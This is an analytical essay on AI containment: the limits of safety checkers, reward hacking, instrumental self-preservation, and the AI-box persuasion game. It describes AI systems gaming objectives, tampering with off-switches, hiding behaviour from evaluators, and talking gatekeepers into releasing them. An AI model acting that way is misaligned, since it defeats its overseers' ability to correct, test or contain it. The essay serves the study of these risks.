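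Any checker that never approves an unsafe program must also fail to approve some safe ones. For any such checker, Pérez-Acle shows how to write a safe program, about as long as the checker, that it will never approve. The program searches for evidence that would make the checker approve it, and misbehaves if it finds any. The checker can't approve this program without approving an unsafe one, so the program never finds the evidence and searches forever without doing harm.

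Anyone who trusts the checker can follow this reasoning and see that the program is safe. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) generalize a similar observation into a theorem in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. If an AI system never gives a wrong answer and people trust that it doesn't, there are problems that those people can solve with a simple proof and the system can't. By the paper's strict definition, one such problem is enough to make the system less than human-level. In practice, operators might not care if the checker rejects a program written only to test it, but a crude checker also rejects useful programs.

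### Predicting a system and limiting it

The theorem shows that nobody can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless before running them. Most boxes limit what a program can do, which doesn't require predicting whether it is harmful. For example, if *HaltHarm* runs on a computer whose harmful instruction isn't connected to anything, nobody needs to know whether the program will ever reach that instruction.

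If a program has a time limit, a checker can always find out whether it will misbehave within that limit by running it to the end. Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, a checker that always answers correctly will take nearly as long as running the program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action. A faster checker must sometimes make a mistake or decline to answer.

Such worst cases are rare among programs that nobody designed to be difficult. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test that ran each one for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but a 32-step test missed only 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none, whatever the program's length. These results are reassuring about accidents, but much less so about an AI system that writes programs to get past a checker, because it would look for those rare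 cases.

Limits on a system can fail in ways the theorem doesn't address. A sandbox may have flaws, or a gatekeeper may let the system out. And if the system is allowed to output a program that people intend to run elsewhere, they still have to predict whether that program is safe.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building limits into the system from the start. They accept that no method can check an arbitrary AI, and recommend assembling systems from parts that have already been proved safe and that always halt. In one of their designs, a judging program checks each output and replaces unacceptable ones with a harmless default. This works for any system that is sure to halt. They admit that the main difficulty is writing a judging program that can recognise unacceptable outputs.

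### Systems that change themselves

A proof about a system applies only to the version that was checked. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) raises this objection to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that a fixed, finite system can be verified, at least in principle. But he uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing their behaviour, and he regards such systems as too narrow to count as general intelligence.

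CSER's distinction applies here too. No method can judge every modification, but operators could refuse any that came without a proof they could check. They would then reject some harmless improvements, just as the cautious checker rejects some harmless programs. Gumbau Mezquita counts such measures as necessary sacrifices of generality. How much this sacrifice matters depends on how useful a system would remain if it could change only in ways that people could verify, which can't be determined from the theorem.

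In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes a time limit instead. Like Alfonseca and colleagues, he uses the halting problem to show that no method can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one that an attacker has altered, will ever misbehave. He then argues that people can efficiently check an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps, a case he calls a "decidable island". This is compatible with Pérez-Acle's result about how much computation checking takes, which matters most when the time limit is enormous compared with the length of the program. But an agent could pass Nayebi's check and still misbehave one step after the check ends.

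Gumbau Mezquita argues that using AI to supervise a general AI would require an endless chain of supervisors, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI itself and would then need its own supervisor. Pérez-Acle partly supports this by proving that a checker which is always right about programs of a given memory size must use roughly that much memory or more. Neither argument applies to a supervisor that is allowed to reject whatever it can't verify. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a small, simple program could check the proofs that a far more capable system produced.

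## Arguments about whether a system would keep to its objective

A system that reliably did what people intended would need much less containment. A common objection to worries about AI escape is that machines already do what people intend, because they only do what they are told. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made a version of this objection in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said the AI agents involved in that year's incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes and called the incidents preventable.

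Pessimists can accept much of this and still worry that people will ask for the wrong thing, that training will instil a different objective from the one they asked for, or that a system will do things nobody mentioned because they help it achieve its objective.

### Three ways an objective can fail

Suppose a company gives a cleaning robot more points the less dirt its camera sees. The robot can earn points by cleaning the floor or by covering the camera.

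| Action | Points scored | Worth to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 9 | 9 |
| Cover the camera | 10 | 0 |

A robot that seeks the highest score will cover the camera because doing so earns an extra point, and the owner will get nothing. This is reward hacking, because the robot has met its objective literally but not as its designers intended. A less capable robot that couldn't reach its own camera would have cleaned the floor.

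If the robot covers the camera on a fraction *f* of days and cleans on the others, its average score is 9 + *f* and its average worth to the owner is 9 − 9*f*. If it starts covering the camera on half of all days, its score rises from 9 to 9.5 while its worth falls from 9 to 4.5, so a company that looked only at the scores would think the robot had improved.

Training can also produce a different objective from the one people specified. Suppose the company drops the camera and has inspectors check every floor by hand, but all the training homes have pale floors and dark dirt. A robot that has learned to remove dark spots will score as well as one that has learned to remove dirt. The difference appears only when a customer has a patterned rug and the robot tries to scrub the pattern off. The company needed more varied training homes, or some way to find out what the robot had learned. Better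 scoring would not have prevented the problem, because the scores were accurate. LeCun's description doesn't fit this case, since nobody asked the robot to remove dark spots.

Finally, a system may adopt sub-goals because they help it achieve its objective. A robot that earns points for clean floors earns none while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay switched on. A robot that delivers parcels or plays chess has the same reason, so pessimists expect some sub-goals to serve almost any objective.

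### The Outcome Pump

The best-known example of a system meeting its objective literally, but not as intended, involves a machine with no intelligence. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome happens. Its owner uses a wheelchair and can't go into a burning building to rescue his mother, so he turns to the device. It doesn't understand English, so he shows it a photograph of her and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes, killing her and throwing her body far from the centre, which satisfies the setting.

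Yudkowsky argues that the request sounded safe only because a human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building. The owner wanted his mother to be alive, healthy and not traumatised. He would have accepted the death of the family dog, but perhaps not of a stranger. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

Whether the pump blows up the building depends on how strongly it favours an explosion over a rescue. In Yudkowsky's description, a pump that resets 99% of heads and 1% of tails turns even odds into 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The final odds are the ordinary odds multiplied by the ratio of the rates at which the pump keeps each outcome. Suppose that firefighters would ordinarily rescue the mother 20% of the time and that an explosion would throw her out once in a million times, making a rescue 200,000 times as likely as an explosion.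 A pump that only required her to be outside would keep both outcomes equally often, so it would almost never blow up the building. An explosion becomes the likelier result only if the pump keeps it at more than 200,000 times the rate at which it keeps a rescue.

A system that meets a request in a fairly ordinary way is therefore much safer than one that searches for the most extreme way. A language model trained only to continue human text is closer to the first kind, because people rarely write about rescuing someone with a gas explosion. Further training for high scores pushes it towards the second kind, and how far depends on the particular training.

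### Forbidding one bad route

In Yudkowsky's story, if the explosion is forbidden, the mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Forbidding one bad route leads a strong optimiser to the best-scoring route still allowed, which is often almost as bad and may differ only slightly from the first.

Suppose the cleaning robot has two more options. Turning the camera to the wall scores 9.8 and is worth nothing, and sweeping dirt under the rug scores 9.5 and is worth 1. If the company forbids covering the camera, the robot turns it to the wall. If the company forbids that too, the robot sweeps the dirt under the rug. If a third rule forbids that, the robot cleans the floor, because no remaining option scores more than 9. Patching works here, and it would work for any robot whose bad options were few and known. The argument against patching is that a more capable system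 has more options, including some that its designers would never think of. Yudkowsky compared the owner to a chimpanzee, which would not think of detonating a nuclear weapon.

A more general rule might exclude all the bad routes at once. The Outcome Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and the device strongly avoids any future in which its owner presses the button. In the story, a burning beam crushes the owner before he can reach it. The button was meant to make the device avoid whatever the owner would regret, but the device could detect only a press, so the button failed in the same way as the robot's camera. A proposal to build an AI whose goal is to stay in its box faces a similar difficulty, because someone has to define what staying inside means.

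LeCun thinks people would handle this as they handle other engineering problems. In a 2019 exchange on Facebook, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he said that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true but is no reason to expect people to build them. Richard Mallah replied that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough.

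LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also disagreed about a real case. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof that capable people do put the wrong objective into a powerful system, while LeCun saw it as an ordinary correction of a side effect. Both descriptions are accurate. The case supports LeCun's view of systems that people can correct after seeing the damage, but also Russell's doubt that people will get the objective right beforehand.

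### Sub-goals that serve almost any objective

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently, whatever they were built to do. He defined these drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he was describing a default that designers could change. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argued that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is turned off.

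He also expected almost all systems to protect their goals from modification and their measurements from corruption. The robot that covers its camera is consistent with this because it aims for a low dirt reading rather than clean floors. By Omohundro's reasoning, it would then stop anyone from uncovering the camera. A robot that aims for clean floors would need a working camera to find the dirt.

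Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants, so a very intelligent system might care only about counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is one such goal, but Bostrom considered preserving one's goals more fundamental, because software can copy itself and a copy with the same goals can carry on the work.

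Bostrom attached conditions to both theses. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and doesn't show which ones companies will build. The case for self-preservation applies to goals that extend some way into the future, and gives a system a reason to survive "to some degree". A system might change its own goals, for instance so that others who could inspect them would trust it. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and a system could try to survive without having one, just as most people file a tax return to avoid trouble and not because they feel an urge to.

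Russell's version was a small mathematical problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off first, but the robot has a button that disables that person. The best plan always includes pressing the button, however unlikely the person is to interfere. Russell stressed that the robot does not need hatred or a survival instinct to do this. The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that in reality attacking people is risky, because they would retaliate.

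One calculation covers both positions. Suppose the cleaning robot will earn 9 points if it finishes the floor, and there is a probability *p* that its owner will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects 9(1 − *p*) points. If it tries to disable the switch, there is a probability *r* that the owner will notice and switch it off for that reason, so it expects 9(1 − *r*) points. Tampering is worthwhile only if *r* is smaller than *p*. In Russell's problem, *r* is zero, so any risk of being switched off makes tampering worthwhile. With *p* at 5% and *r* at 30%, the robot expects 8.55 points from leaving the switch alone and 6.3 from tampering with it. A more capable robot with the same objective that could cut *r* to 1% would expect 8.91 points from tampering, so it would do better to tamper.

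Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, made a similar point about conflict with humanity as a whole. An AI that is unsure of winning such a conflict is less likely to succeed and has less reason to try, since cooperation may serve its goals better. This is reassuring about systems of moderate ability, but it also makes their cooperation weak evidence of how stronger systems with the same goals would behave.

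The kind of safeguard LeCun has in mind would work well in this example. With *r* at 1%, tampering gains the robot only 0.36 points, so a penalty of one point would stop it. But the penalty covers only what its designers count as tampering. If the robot could talk its owner out of using the switch, it would get the same benefit without the penalty. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares described the earlier arguments as intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to formalize them mathematically. Mathematics can show which plan is best for a given objective, but not that a trained system has that objective or would find the plan.

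### The sceptics' case

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, LeCun and Zador mainly argued that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. They wrote that intelligence helps a system reach goals but doesn't supply them. In their view, humans have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured ancestors who had one, and AI systems have no such history. LeCun and Zador also pointed out that orangutans are highly intelligent but live mostly alone, and that females don't seek dominance.

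This argument is a good reply to anyone who expects a machine to develop human ambitions. It doesn't answer Omohundro or Bostrom, who agree that intelligence doesn't supply goals but argue that a system would try to preserve itself in order to achieve whatever goal it already has. Training is also a form of selection, so if systems that kept themselves running tended to score better, it could favour that behaviour without anyone intending it.

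LeCun also replied directly to the sub-goal argument. He said that a robot loses its reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, so people can then turn it off. This follows from the argument itself, and it suggests giving systems short tasks with a definite end, but companies also want systems that run a project for months. LeCun added that instrumental sub-goals influence behaviour much less than built-in objectives do, and that a second machine designed only to stop a rogue one would beat it, given similar computing resources. He based the claim about the second machine on the view that specialised machines always beat general ones, which was more natural to believe in 2019 than it is now.

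The philosopher Maarten Boudry takes the biological point further in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (2026). According to the summary published by Human Progress, he holds that properly designed systems have goals that are conditional and controlled from outside, so they need not develop ambitions of their own. This claim covers only properly designed systems, so Russell could agree with it. His complaint was that the standard way of building AI gives a system a fixed objective and assumes that the objective is right.

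By the end of the exchange, LeCun had listed several points on which he thought they might agree. These were that nobody can predict all the consequences of a set of incentives, that people must therefore be able to update a system's objective, and that they must do so whenever bad effects emerge. He thought the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system whose objective nobody could change. This does seem to be the central question, and Bostrom's argument about preserving goals applies directly to it. A system that expects its developers to change its objective has a reason to prevent the change, or to hide the behaviour that would prompt it. LeCun's remedy of updating the objective therefore works best on systems that cannot yet do either.

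The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the discussion, suggested that the two sides might also have different standards. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when everyone's survival was at stake. If so, they could disagree about what to do even if they agreed on every technical question.

### Understanding what people mean

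Language models have given the sceptics an argument they didn't have in 2007. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can tell, without a list of exceptions, that someone who wants his mother out of a burning building wants her alive. It can usually fill in the unstated parts of a request better than the person who made it could. The Outcome Pump fails because it understands nothing, so on this argument it is a poor guide to systems that can interpret requests this well.

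In a note added to his essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed a superintelligence would fail to understand or predict human values. He said the essay was about how much people would have to get a system to want. Call-centre staff, similarly, can know perfectly well what the company wants and still hang up early to close more calls.

A system's ability to understand what people mean still makes the problem smaller. Yudkowsky's essay allowed for one safe kind of genie, to whom a person could say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". In 2007 nobody could have expressed that wish to a machine. Developers now can, without first writing down an entire human morality. They must also train the system to act on what it understands, and people disagree about whether their methods do that.

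Paul Christiano doubts that training gives systems the goals people intend. His doubts carry some weight because he helped to invent the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called the method a temporary "band-aid" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November. They warned that it rewards a system for scoring highly and doesn't teach it to genuinely help people. Hinton added that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals they intended.

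A model that knows what people mean can use that knowledge to do what they want, or to work out what will look good to whoever is grading it. Both usually lead to the same behavior, so training rewards both. When the grader makes a mistake, however, training rewards the model that aims for a good grade. Better graders make such cases rarer, but judging the work gets harder as it goes beyond what people can check.

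Christiano said in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that he expected better graders and fixes for known reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models. He thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), where they consider it very likely that a superintelligence would pursue the wrong goals. These are expert judgements, and there are no past superintelligences to check them against. The mechanism Christiano describes is easier to test than his probabilities.

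### What each side expects people to observe

If LeCun is right, corrections should last. When developers penalise a shortcut, the system should return to the intended work rather than find a similar shortcut, even as systems become more capable. Investigators should be able to trace incidents to missing safeguards that competent engineers could have supplied. If Christiano is right, each round of fixes should work for a while, but the remaining shortcuts should be harder for graders to see, so recorded cheating could fall while actual cheating rose.

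A surprise inspection can distinguish these. In the robot example, the gap between the average score and the average worth to the owner is 10*f*, so a gap of one point means the robot is covering its camera one day in ten. LeCun's view implies that the gap will shrink as developers correct the scoring, while Christiano's implies that it will eventually grow, at least on work that graders can't easily check.

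If the sub-goal argument is right, a system should resist being switched off when that would interrupt its task, but not when the task is finished or another system will complete it. Resistance that continued after the task was over would suggest a learned habit or an imitation of human writing. If systems resisted only when testers had told them to succeed at any cost, that would support LeCun's position. Laboratories have since run tests of this kind on language models.

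Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil discussed how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem nice. Someone who thinks training instils what people intend will count every year of such behaviour as evidence, but anyone who accepts Shulman's argument would expect the same from systems too weak to gain by behaving otherwise. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a warning by Christiano, in another lecture, that systems can recognise when people are testing them and are already adjusting their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. A test result is more informative if the testers can show that the system did not know it was being tested.

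## The AI-box game, in which a person plays the AI

If operators can't be sure of a system's objective, containment depends heavily on the person who decides whether to release it. The AI-box game tests how well such a person resists persuasion. Two people talk by text, one playing a contained AI and the other its gatekeeper. The AI player wins by persuading the gatekeeper to let the AI out.

### The claim behind the game

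The game grew out of an argument Yudkowsky had many times about whether a sealed computer could contain an AI. The other person couldn't imagine being talked into releasing an AI, because a gatekeeper can always say no. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI, with the other person as gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could decide beforehand to believe anything, and would receive $10 for still refusing to release the AI after at least two hours.

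Yudkowsky claims that a superhuman mind could take over a human one through a text-only terminal, while his opponents claim that nothing anyone typed could make them open the box. A win by the person playing the AI can refute the opponents' claim, but it can't confirm Yudkowsky's, because neither player is superhuman. A win by the gatekeeper doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim either, since a stronger mind might have found an argument that the person playing the AI missed.

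Yudkowsky (2002) announced the results of the first two games in *AI-Box Experiments*, a mailing list post from that July, and linked to a suggested set of rules. The players in those games had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. He wrote the other rules after the second game, and said he had voluntarily followed the ones for the AI player both times.

### How the rules favour each side

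| Rule | Favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The gatekeeper must keep talking for at least two hours | AI player | The gatekeeper can't win by walking away |
| The AI player can't lose before the time is up, and can win afterwards if the gatekeeper keeps talking | AI player | The gatekeeper can't destroy the AI for arguing |
| One gatekeeper has both the power and the right to release the AI | AI player | There is only one person to persuade |
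| The AI player may lie, and decides how the AI was built and what any test of it shows | AI player | The gatekeeper can't expose a lie by testing |
| Neither player reveals what was said, unless both agree | AI player | Later gatekeepers can't study what worked |
| The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily | Gatekeeper | Tricks and partial leaks don't count |
| The AI player can't offer rewards or make threats outside the game | Gatekeeper | Bribery and blackmail are off limits |
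| The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason, or drop out of character | Gatekeeper | No argument needs an answer |
| The gatekeeper settles disputes about the rules | Gatekeeper | The AI player can't win on a technicality |

The rule on voluntary release makes the game harder than a real escape would be. A real AI might get free if its gatekeeper built a machine from its blueprints or gave it a limited internet connection, but an AI player who persuaded the gatekeeper to do either would not win. In one later game, the AI player lost despite obtaining the medical databases of 500 hospitals and live video from people's phones, and getting nanobots released into the atmosphere.

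The rule on tests makes the game easier for the AI player, although the gatekeeper can ignore any result and still refuse to let the AI out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can supply one and declare that it works. The AI player also decides what an inspection of the AI's code finds, because Yudkowsky assumed that an advanced AI could disguise its own thoughts. The game therefore can't show whether a real inspection would catch a dishonest AI.

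Yudkowsky explained the secrecy three days after his announcement. He expected people who read a transcript to say that they would not have been convinced. He thought that if they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them. He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", as if he had found a way to persuade anyone. He later said that there had been no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way".

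In theory the gatekeeper has an enormous advantage, because anyone who typed "no" every few minutes for two hours would win. Yudkowsky didn't claim the game was fair. He wrote that the players were trying to settle a disputed question, and that it was a legitimate answer if one side had no chance of winning.

### Yudkowsky's five games

Both gatekeepers in 2002 let Yudkowsky out. Nathan Russell gave up $10 by doing so in March, and David McFadzean gave up $20 in July. McFadzean knew that Russell had given in but did not think this proved anything.

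Yudkowsky described three more games in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). People had begun to offer him sums such as $5,000 if he could persuade them to release him. He thought they were curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could do it, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose, then won the first game, against Carl Shulman, and lost the next two, against Russell Wallace and a player called D. Alex. He then stopped, because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

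Yudkowsky won three of five games, or 60%, but five games allow only a very rough estimate of his true success rate. The exact 95% interval runs from about 15%, at which gatekeepers would hold out in about six games out of seven, to about 95%, at which 19 out of 20 would give in. A player with a 15% chance of winning each game would win three or more out of five only about 2.5% of the time, and a player with a 95% chance would win three or fewer about as rarely.

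The interval also assumes that all five games were equally hard, but they may not have been. A gatekeeper who gave in lost thousands of dollars in the later games, but only missed out on $10 or $20 in 2002. Yudkowsky won both of the 2002 games and only one of the three later ones, and Shulman, who released him in that one, had set out to ignore the money because he wanted to see the methods. This suggests that gatekeepers are much harder to persuade when they have a real reason to refuse, but the pattern could easily be chance. If the stakes made no difference and the three wins fell at random among the five games, there would be a 30% chance that both 2002 games were wins.

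### The later games

Other people played the game, and some published their results. The Alignment Forum lists 26 trials by Justin Corwin. A LessWrong user called Tuxedage played a series of games in 2013, including those described in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (Tuxedage, 2013). *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) describes giving in to a player called Ra. Another player wrote *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* after devising a new strategy that failed.

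| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Justin Corwin | 26 trials with people he approached | Released on many occasions, but not all |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | MixedNuts | Not released |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Not released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | Not released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Not released |
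| Late 2013 | Tuxedage | Two further games | Released both times |
| 2015 or later | The writer of *Gatekeeper Victory* | DaemonicSigil | Not released |
| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | Released |

Corwin set no time limit and approached his gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. A commenter on Tuxedage's post recalled a series of games that another reader took to be Corwin's, but warned that the memory was "extremely fallible". In the commenter's account, everyone released the AI except one woman, who considered AI research immoral and refused to discuss the matter past a certain point. If the account is accurate, Corwin succeeded far more often than Yudkowsky, perhaps partly because his gatekeepers hadn't volunteered to prove that they could resist.

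Tuxedage thought the original rules let gatekeepers avoid engaging, so Tuxedage banned them from multitasking or typing "k" after every message without considering it. SoundLogic released Tuxedage under these rules, at a cost of $40, but after thinking it over no longer stood by the decision. SoundLogic described going through a phase of wanting to let the AI out. Such a phase would be enough for a real system to escape, because a gatekeeper who regretted the release the next day might not be able to undo it.

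Tuxedage then accepted the two highest bidders as gatekeepers, to find out whether the win had been luck. Tuxedage reported in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* that the gatekeepers paid $300 to play and would have owed $750 if they lost. The first, Alexei, negotiated the power to decide the facts of the imagined world. If Tuxedage argued that 150,000 people died every day the AI stayed in its box, Alexei could answer that in this world nobody died. Alexei held out for two and a half hours and about 13,000 words. The second gatekeeper, who stayed anonymous, held out for five hours and 17,000 words.

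Before the games, Tuxedage estimated a 90% chance of beating Alexei and an 85% chance of beating the anonymous gatekeeper. If those estimates had been right, the chance of losing both games would have been only 1.5%. Tuxedage gave the first estimate before agreeing to Alexei's rule change, which accounts for some of the error. Even so, Tuxedage judged the chance of winning poorly despite having already won once.

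The two later wins brought Tuxedage's record as the AI to three wins and three losses, which gives an interval from about 12% to 88%. Adding Yudkowsky's games gives six wins in eleven and an interval from about 23% to 83%. This is still very wide, and combining the games ignores the differences between the two players and their rules.

Datawitch, the gatekeeper, expected to win easily and barely prepared, but gave in after about four hours. No money was at stake, and the players hadn't announced the game publicly in advance. They lived together, so they played in separate rooms and communicated only by text. Datawitch pointed out that Ra, who played the AI, knew the gatekeeper well, but that an AI with access to someone's private messages would also know that person well.

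Nearly all of these players kept their conversations secret. The Alignment Forum lists one published log, from a game between the users MileyCyrus and Dorikka. A gatekeeper from another game read the logs of two of Tuxedage's games and confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

### Who plays, and which games get reported

Yudkowsky said in 2002 that he would play only against people who advocated boxing a superhuman AI and couldn't imagine how it would persuade them. This was a sensible way to choose opponents whose claim he could refute, but the results don't show how often a typical person would give in, or how well a gatekeeper chosen by a laboratory would resist. Most of the known gatekeepers came from a small community that takes unusual arguments very seriously, and one commenter on Tuxedage's post wondered whether this made them easier to persuade. A laboratory could instead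 choose people for their stubbornness.

Players also don't report every game. In the comments on Datawitch's post, at least two people said they had won as gatekeepers in games they hadn't written up. One suggested that gatekeepers seldom report wins they consider predictable. This could distort the record a great deal. Suppose that AI players win only 5% of all games, and that people report every AI win but only one gatekeeper win in ten. AI players would then appear to win about 34% of the time.

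Yudkowsky's rules call for announcing each game and its stakes publicly before playing, which partly guards against selective reporting. If everyone did this, readers could count the games whose results never appeared. His own first two results are also harder to dismiss as successes picked from among many failures, because he said in 2002 that he had played only twice.

Some readers of Datawitch's post tried to settle the matter by betting. One offered to play as gatekeeper, staking $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000, or ten times both amounts. At those odds, the AI player would profit on average if their chance of winning were above one in eleven (about 9%). That is below the bottom of the interval for Yudkowsky's record, so an AI player with the same chance as Yudkowsky should accept. But the bet also gives the gatekeeper a $10,000 reason to keep the AI in the box, which might reduce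 that chance considerably.

### What the gatekeeper has to lose

Hal Finney, a computer scientist on the 2002 mailing list, soon questioned how committed the gatekeepers had been. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, he called the results fascinating but asked what the gatekeepers, who had said they were firmly resolved, imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He also asked why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. Finney suggested letting other people question each gatekeeper in public beforehand and offer reasons for refusing to release the AI. Yudkowsky replied that he would suggest this the next time he set up a game.

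A gatekeeper in the game knows that nothing dangerous will get out, so they might release the AI because an argument was clever, or to see what would happen, but refuse if lives depended on it. A real gatekeeper would have more to fear from releasing a hostile system, but also more to gain from one that could cure a disease.

Datawitch replied that the game is also easier for the gatekeeper in several ways. Someone who can resist for two hours might not be able to keep doing so as a full-time job. A real system could also look for ways out that don't involve the gatekeeper, while the AI player can win only by persuasion. Datawitch concluded only that the AI player's wins are weak evidence about a superintelligence, and didn't claim that these differences exactly balance the game's lower stakes.

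### What secrecy hides

Because the logs are secret, outsiders can't check why a gatekeeper gave in. The AI player might have argued that news of a release would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously. This would break the rule against using considerations from outside the game, but only the players would know. Yudkowsky said he had not bribed anyone or otherwise violated the spirit of the game. His two defeats also count against the suspicion that he staged the results, since he would have had little reason to stage a defeat.

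A transcript would also let readers judge whether the argument could work outside the game. If the argument appealed to the gatekeeper's curiosity about the game itself, for example, a laboratory would learn very little from it. Yudkowsky was right that refuting one argument doesn't protect a reader from a different one. That is a reason to read transcripts carefully, but it doesn't make an unseen argument any stronger.

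The players also had personal reasons for secrecy. Datawitch's conversation with Ra included things that one of them would not have wanted on a public website, and they thought the conversation would have gone differently without privacy. A commenter proposed that a trusted third party read the log and answer a few questions, such as whether the AI player had bribed the gatekeeper. The checks on Tuxedage's games worked similarly. They make fabrication less likely, but readers still can't judge the arguments for themselves.

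Secrecy may also make gatekeepers seem weaker than they would be with training. Tuxedage had published advice on playing the AI, including using a prepared script. The anonymous gatekeeper studied it, used deception to disrupt the script, and recognised the main line of attack just in time. According to the account Tuxedage published, the gatekeeper thought there was a large chance they would have given in without that advice. A laboratory could train its gatekeepers on full transcripts, which would help them against familiar methods but might not help against a system that invented new ones.

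### A gatekeeper who cannot leave

A real gatekeeper could end the conversation, sleep on the decision or ask a colleague. In the game, if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the players pretend the week has passed and the AI player continues immediately. Some later players also counted leaving the conversation as a win for the AI. A commenter on *AI Box Experiment Are People Still Interested* objected that cutting off a threatening AI might be a good outcome in reality, but the gatekeeper would lose the game by doing so.

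In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread started by Byzantine Laser on a role-playing game's forum, one participant pointed out that many prisoners presumably argue for their release but very few get out that way. A prison has several layers of checks, and staff who break the rules face punishment. Another participant noted that psychologists regularly talk to prisoners without having the keys to their cells. A laboratory could likewise separate the people who talk to a system from those who can release it. The comparison is less reassuring for a superintelligence, since prisoners are no better at persuasion than their guards.

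Yudkowsky proposed versions of the game with several gatekeepers, but said he didn't have time to run them himself. Adding gatekeepers could make a box more or less secure, depending on how many of them must agree to release the AI. Suppose an AI player had a 60% chance of persuading each of three gatekeepers, independently of the others. If all three had to agree, the chance of release would fall to about 22%. If a majority were enough, it would rise to 65%, and if any one of them could open the box, it would rise to 94%.

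A committee's members would also influence one another. Yudkowsky suggested testing this with a version of the game in which the AI could talk secretly to any gatekeeper, who could then tell the others about the conversation, truthfully or not.

### What a release can prove

The main argument for taking the game seriously is that a superintelligence should be at least as persuasive as a person. If a person can persuade a gatekeeper in two hours, a superintelligence could do the same in the same situation, if necessary by using the same words. The argument is sound, but it applies only to that situation, and not to a gatekeeper who can leave, consult others and run real tests, and who believes the danger is real.

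One genuine release is enough to refute a gatekeeper's claim that nobody could talk them into opening the box. The win rate and the way the players were chosen don't matter here, because the claim was that it could never happen. A release also shows that failing to imagine a persuasive argument is poor evidence that none exists. Yudkowsky's explanation was that the mind of someone who can't imagine one has searched for a path and not yet found it. He described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left readers to decide whether that was better than no evidence.

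Neither releases nor gatekeeper wins could prove whether a superintelligence would talk its way out of a well-run box. A thousand releases would show that people often give in when they guard the box alone, can't leave and have little to lose. If gatekeepers won 300 games in a row, there would be good reason to put a human player's chance of success below 1%, but this would set no limit on the chance for a far more persuasive system.

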